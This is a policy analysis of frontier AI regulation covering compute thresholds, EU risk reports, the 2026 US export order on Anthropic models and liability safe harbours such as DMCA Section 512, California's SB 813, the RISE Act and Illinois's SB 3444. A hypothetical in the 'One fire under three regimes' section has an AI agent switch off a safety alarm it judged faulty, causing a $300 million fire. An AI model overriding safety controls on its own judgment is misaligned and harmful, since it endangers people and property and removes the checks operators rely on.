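On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains in capability, but still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

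The compute threshold is a serious problem for the American laws. California and New York set it at 10²⁶ operations, so some of the most capable models of 2026 may not legally have been frontier models. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but the laws were supposed to make such reports mandatory. Kaplan also said that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high, so an official who relies on them may assume that the law covers a model when it does not.

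The gap will widen if algorithms keep improving. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (2025), by Ho and colleagues, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a year after a model is trained with 10²⁶ operations, a developer could match it with about 1.7 × 10²⁵. After roughly fifteen months, the developer would need less than 10²⁵, the European threshold.

Europe's law is better prepared because its threshold is a tenth of California's and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. California requires officials to review its definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

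Lowering the threshold indefinitely would bring in small companies and universities whose models are no longer remarkable. A better rule might use computing power, or a company's total spending on AI, to decide who must test a model, and then use the test results to decide who has the heavier duties. Developers would then have a stronger reason to design easy tests.

### Whether risk reports become paperwork

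A company can write a long risk assessment without changing anything, and on 3 December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of something close to this. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out the preliminary view that Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements, but that the risk stayed largely unchanged through its first four annual reports. Scammers used AI-made images of public figures, much as they allegedly did in *Bouck*. Meta can still contest the findings.

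In the first year of audits, auditors examined 19 services, and all but one of the reports included negative conclusions, according to the Dutch magazine Compact. The company then has a month to explain how it will respond, and the Commission decides whether to take the matter further. A negative conclusion does not itself lead to a fine.

The Temu case is the best evidence that risk reports are useful. Temu's risk assessment for 2024 relied on general information about online shopping and seriously underestimated how often customers would find illegal goods. The Commission hired testers to buy products from the site, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests (European Commission, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The report mattered because it committed Temu to a claim that others could check. Without the report,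 officials would have had to show what Temu knew about its chargers, as lawyers in New Mexico had to show what Meta knew.

A regulator can test a released AI model in a similar way, by paying for access and trying to make it misbehave. It cannot buy access to a model that a developer uses only inside the company, and hardly anyone can run a test equivalent to ordering the faulty charger when the danger is a pandemic. Checking reports on frontier AI therefore depends more on access to the company's records. Under the Illinois law, an auditor should see some of these records, but California and New York mostly rely on what the developer writes.

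Supporters of light rules are right that this work costs money and can produce very little. The cost is a weak objection when the law covers only companies with revenue above $500 million. The lack of results is a stronger objection. Evidence from Europe so far suggests that reports change a company's behaviour mainly when an official tests them and can impose a penalty.

### What happened without a statute in June 2026

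The Trump administration used none of these mechanisms when it imposed export controls on Anthropic in June 2026. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and applied to every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic shut off both models for all customers that night to ensure it complied (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The department lifted the controls after the company added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). OpenAI released its next model under the government's supervision.

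Officials based the order on worries about what the models could do, not on a threshold of users or computing power. Capability is arguably the right concern, but there was no published rule on which capabilities would lead to a ban.

Executives at frontier companies told Politico that this was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed (Constantin, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, 2026). Their industry had donated heavily to Trump, hoping he would leave it alone. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent and fair "statutory process".

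The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this "presidential regulation". According to Ramzanali and Lenhart's summary, Meyer and Sitaraman argue that it is less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or ordinary agency rules. If they are right, Congress's failure to pass a law on frontier AI has not produced light-touch regulation, because companies are largely free only until an official decides to intervene, and there are few limits on what the official can demand.

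Someone who prefers light rules could accept all of this and still argue that the Commerce Department was using an export power granted by Congress, which could narrow that power without creating a new regulator. A defender of the order could add that officials acted within days and got better safeguards, while a hearing might have left a dangerous model online for weeks.

Speed is a good reason to include an emergency power in a statute, as the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act did in July. The proposal to narrow the export power is consistent, but it would leave the government with no clear way to stop a model that really was dangerous, and a president would probably look for another old law to use. The light touch of the 1990s also rested partly on legislation. AOL could tell from Section 230 which lawsuits a court had to dismiss, but in June 2026 Anthropic had no statute specifying which capabilities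 would lead to an order or which safeguards would end it.

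## Legal protection in exchange for meeting a standard

Legislators can tell AI companies in advance which precautions will protect them in court. This arrangement is called a conditional safe harbour. Congress created one for online services in 1998 to cover copyright claims, and legislators have since proposed similar ones for AI.

### How Section 512 works

The copyright bargain is Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). It covers companies that transmit, temporarily store, host or link to other people's material. For a host, such as a video site, the procedure set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 17* works like this:

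1. The host names an agent to receive complaints and adopts a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances".
2. A copyright owner sends the agent a notice that identifies the work and the copy, and declares a good-faith belief that nobody authorised the copy.
3. The host removes the copy "expeditiously" and tells the user who posted it.
4. The user can send a counter-notice, declaring under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The user must also give a name and address and agree to the jurisdiction of a federal court.
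5. The host restores the material 10 to 14 business days later, unless the copyright owner has sued the user by then.

Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim in a notice or counter-notice must pay for the damage it causes.

A host can lose its protection even without receiving a notice if it knows of an infringing copy, or of facts that make the infringement obvious, and leaves the copy up. It can also lose protection if it profits directly from infringement it could control, or doesn't enforce its policy on repeat infringers. Even then, the copyright owner has to win an ordinary lawsuit to hold the host liable.

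Section 230, by contrast, has no such conditions. Suppose somebody posts the baker's own photograph of her shop on the neighbourhood forum, with a caption saying that she puts chalk in her flour. She can probably get the photograph removed within days by sending a copyright notice, but the forum can still leave the caption up.

### Mistaken and abusive notices

In *Zeran*, Judge Wilkinson predicted that if services could be held liable once notified, they would delete whatever anyone complained about. Section 512 has tested that prediction for copyright. Loren (2011) points out that no neutral person assesses the copyright owner's claim and that a host has a strong incentive to comply automatically.

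The volume of notices makes checking harder. Google received 734 notices in the first few years on record, in the early 2000s, according to CREATe, a copyright research centre. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) drew a random sample from more than 108 million requests that copyright owners had sent over six months, mostly to Google's web search. Lawyers and law students compared the sampled requests with the material they targeted.

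Nearly 30% of the takedown requests were questionable. In about 4% of requests, the material didn't match the work named in the notice, which implies about 4.5 million clearly faulty requests in the whole set. Other requests were less clear, including about one in 14 that raised a question of fair use, which lets people use parts of a work without permission in some circumstances. A court might have sided with the copyright owner in those cases. Google nevertheless acted on 97.5% of requests, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*.

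Requests to Google's image search were worse, with 70% raising serious questions. But one person had sent 53% of the sample, and all of her requests were probably invalid. Without her requests, the figure falls to about 36%.

*Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* (Nova Southeastern University) objects that the 30% figure describes notices sent mainly to Google, which had helped pay for the research. Google did not review the results before publication, but the objection about the sample is fair. Urban and her colleagues also interviewed online services, most of which still received few notices and had staff check them. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) adds that many studies of this kind come from people who want to protect free expression, and that little comparable research exists on hosts that ignore valid complaints.

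Services told Urban and her colleagues that users rarely send counter-notices, which are meant to correct mistaken removals. On YouTube, uploaders contested just over 7% of the removal requests made through its public web form in the second half of 2023, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Uploaders may accept a wrongful removal because they don't want to give a stranger their address and invite a lawsuit.

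The penalty for false notices is also weak. In 2007 Universal Music had YouTube remove a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. The child's mother sued for misrepresentation, and a federal appeals court agreed that the company had to consider fair use before sending a takedown notice. But it held that a sincere belief that the use was not fair would be enough, even if that belief was unreasonable. The parties did not settle until 2018.

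Copyright owners, by contrast, complain that pirates upload the same film again as soon as a host removes it. In 2020 the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Report on Section 512* called the system "unbalanced", but the Office recommended no wholesale changes. Libraries told Congress that the system was working as intended, though they agreed that abuse of notices was a serious problem (Band, 2020). Wilkinson was therefore largely right about excessive deletion at the biggest services. But the host does remove the baker's photograph, and both hosts and copyright owners told Urban and her colleagues that they rely on the system.

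### Cox and the value of a safe harbour

In 2018 a federal appeals court held that Cox, an internet provider, had lost its Section 512 protection because it hardly enforced its policy on repeat copyright infringers. In a second case, a jury ordered Cox to pay music companies $1 billion. On 25 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cox. It held that a provider is not liable merely because it knows that customers will use its service to infringe (Perkins Coie, *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*).

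Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but warned that the majority's reasoning made the safe harbour obsolete, according to National Law Review. A provider that can ignore repeat infringers without liability has little reason to meet the safe harbour's conditions. Perkins Coie expects most providers to keep meeting them anyway, as an extra layer of defence.

The same problem would affect a voluntary safe harbour for AI. A developer will accept expensive conditions only if it expects to lose lawsuits without the protection. If victims find it hard to prove negligence against AI companies, few developers will opt in, however sensible the standard.

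### California's SB 813

Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, proposed a much broader shield for AI in March 2025. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, describes the original plan. The state's attorney general would designate private bodies, which would each write a plan for checking AI models and certify those that passed. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, the developer would have a complete defence unless its misconduct was intentional. The committee read the defence as also covering businesses that used the model.

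Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifying body and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify. Trial lawyers and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. The Chamber complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were too vague. Businesses may also have worried that a voluntary certificate would become compulsory in practice once customers and insurers expected one.

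The bill later lost its liability protection. McNerney first replaced it with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim produced evidence against it. That version stalled in committee in May 2025, according to Plural Policy. The bill that returned in January 2026 listed no liability protection among its provisions, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

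Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for the reviewers, now called independent verification organisations (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers don't have to hire one, and if somebody sues, a developer's passed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting audits needed to comply with state law.

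In January TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". The complaint remains partly valid because the law neither requires a review nor guarantees protection to a developer that pays for one. A good review might still persuade a jury, an insurer or a hospital choosing between two products. The Great American AI Act, the federal draft of June 2026, avoided the problem by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations twice a year, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes. The federal draft left ordinary lawsuits in place.

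### The RISE Act and Illinois's SB 3444

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in June 2025. It concerns AI that licensed professionals use in their work for clients, such as a program that helps a doctor read scans. The bill would require the developer to publish a model card, which describes the training data, tests and known limitations, and a specification, which contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. The developer would also have to warn professionals about the ways the program fails.

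In return, a patient could not sue the developer over the program's errors but could still sue the doctor. In her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Senator Cynthia Lummis denied that this was "blanket immunity". PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th)* lists the bill as still in committee. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

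An Illinois bill of February 2026, SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided that they had published a safety protocol, followed it before release and published a report on the model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or to cause at least $1 billion of property damage, either through a weapon of mass destruction or through its own conduct that would be a crime if a human did it.

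Because of the threshold, a careless developer could have to pay for all the injuries if its model helped to poison 99 people, but might pay nothing if the model helped to poison 100.

OpenAI backed Illinois bill SB 3444, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). Experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass. The last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) is a referral on 18 February. Illinois passed a different law that year, which requires audits.

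| | Condition | Claims it blocks | Who checks | How a company loses protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 512 (1998) | Remove copies after notice and close repeat infringers' accounts | Damages for users' copyright infringement | Copyright owners, then a court | It ignores notices or obvious infringement, or doesn't enforce its policy |
| SB 813, first version (2025) | A certificate from a private body | Injury and property damage, except from intentional misconduct | The private body, which the attorney general designates | The body withdraws the certificate |
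| SB 813, as enacted (2026) | None | None | A verification organisation, if the developer hires one | There is no protection to lose |
| RISE Act (2025, not passed) | Publish a model card, a specification and warnings | Errors in professional use, except from recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud | Nobody in advance, then a court | It doesn't update the documents within 30 days of a new version or newly found flaw, and harm results |
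| SB 3444 (2026 bill) | Publish and follow a safety protocol, and publish a report | Catastrophes, unless the developer was reckless or intended them | Nobody in advance, then a court | It didn't follow its protocol before release |

### One fire under three regimes

Suppose a warehouse company lets an AI agent run its cooling and alarms. The agent switches off a temperature alarm it judges faulty, stored batteries overheat, and the fire destroys $300 million of neighbouring property. The agent's model had passed an approved review, its certificate was valid at the time, and the company had used the agent sensibly.

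The outcome may depend on whether the developer had any warning. For example, its engineers might have seen the agent switch off alarms in tests two months earlier, and its managers might have postponed the repair.

| | The developer had no warning | The developer ignored a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | The neighbours bear the loss | The neighbours bear the loss |
| Conditional safe harbour (first SB 813) | The neighbours bear the loss | The neighbours bear the loss |
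| Ordinary negligence law | The neighbours probably bear the loss | The developer probably pays |

In a negligence case, the developer could use the review as evidence that it was careful, and the neighbours could use the test records to argue that it wasn't. If the neighbours have insurance, their insurers pay first and can then sue the developer to recover the money. Either kind of protection would also block that lawsuit, so insurers would pass the cost on to all their customers through higher premiums.

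A certified developer that really was careful would probably win under negligence law anyway. The safe harbour saves it the expense and uncertainty of a trial, which matters a lot to a small company. But a careless certified developer avoids paying the whole $300 million.

The details of the safe harbour can change the second column. McNerney's presumption of care is rebuttable, so the neighbours could use the test records to overcome it. A 30-day deadline like the one in the RISE Act would have ended the developer's protection before the fire, because the developer had known of the flaw for two months. If the rule instead made an exception for recklessness, the lawyers would argue about how serious the warning had been.

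### Whether anyone knows the standard

Section 512's main condition is easy to check, since a host has either removed a film or left it up. It is much harder to say what a developer must do to make a frontier model safe. Trade groups told California's legislators that the system for auditing AI was "virtually non-existent" and lacked agreed procedures.

Fathom answers that expert bodies can update their standards faster than an agency can, and compares them to the private board that writes American accounting rules. Anthropic argued in 2024 that people would learn which tests work by building a trial system and studying the results. That argument supports starting to review models now, but not protecting developers from lawsuits before anyone knows whether the reviews work. California's final law lets reviewers learn while courts keep the power to disagree with them.

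The RISE Act and the Illinois bill avoid the problem by requiring disclosure instead of safety. A developer could arguably disclose that its program misses one tumour in five and still be immune from liability when it misses one. Defenders of the bills can reply that a doctor who has read the warning will order a second test.

### Reviewers paid by developers

The Judiciary Committee warned that certifying bodies would compete by being lenient, as Bullock expects Illinois's auditors to do. Under the enacted SB 813, a developer can pay its reviewer a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. A reviewer that hopes to be hired again the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

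The way auditors are paid can greatly affect how honestly they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment described in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

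Supporters of independent verification could adopt the same design. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the government fund AI evaluators or arrange a shared fund. But rechecking a judgement about a frontier model would be harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, which is a standard procedure, because the recheck would need a second team of experts with the same access as the first.

### A minimum that becomes a maximum

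Once a certificate protects a developer from lawsuits, further precautions cost money without reducing its legal risk. The Judiciary Committee expected developers to do just enough to stay certified. It also worried that businesses using a certified model would avoid looking for dangers, so that nobody could later accuse them of intending harm.

American courts have long refused to treat common practice as proof of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, though few tugs carried radios at the time. Similarly, under California's final law, a jury can still find that a developer should have done more than the audit required.

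Supporters reply that the original bill required "heightened care", a stricter standard than negligence law sets. If most developers would otherwise do less, even a standard that nobody exceeds could make AI safer.

Section 512 also suggests that some companies will exceed a minimum if they have a commercial reason. Urban and her colleagues found services that filtered uploads or made private agreements with copyright owners, though the law required neither. YouTube's matching system lets owners take the advertising revenue from a copy instead of removing it, and owners did so for more than 90% of claims in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. An AI developer can't share revenue with the future victims of a disaster, so it has less commercial reason to exceed the minimum.

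### Victims without compensation

Opponents of the first version of SB 813 gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down an airliner. If the drone's software had been certified, the passengers' families could not have made its developer pay damages.

Lummis answers that professionals remain responsible to their clients, and most doctors carry insurance. But a doctor who reasonably trusted the program may not have been negligent. The patient could not then win a claim against the doctor and would have no right to sue the developer.

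Congress handled a similar problem differently with childhood vaccines. Since 1988 a federal programme has compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault. The programme is funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease it prevents, and manufacturers are largely protected from lawsuits. None of the AI bills includes such a fund. A fund could work for occasional injuries, such as those from a misread scan, but an event on the scale covered by the Illinois bill could empty it at once, and taxpayers would probably have to pay the rest.
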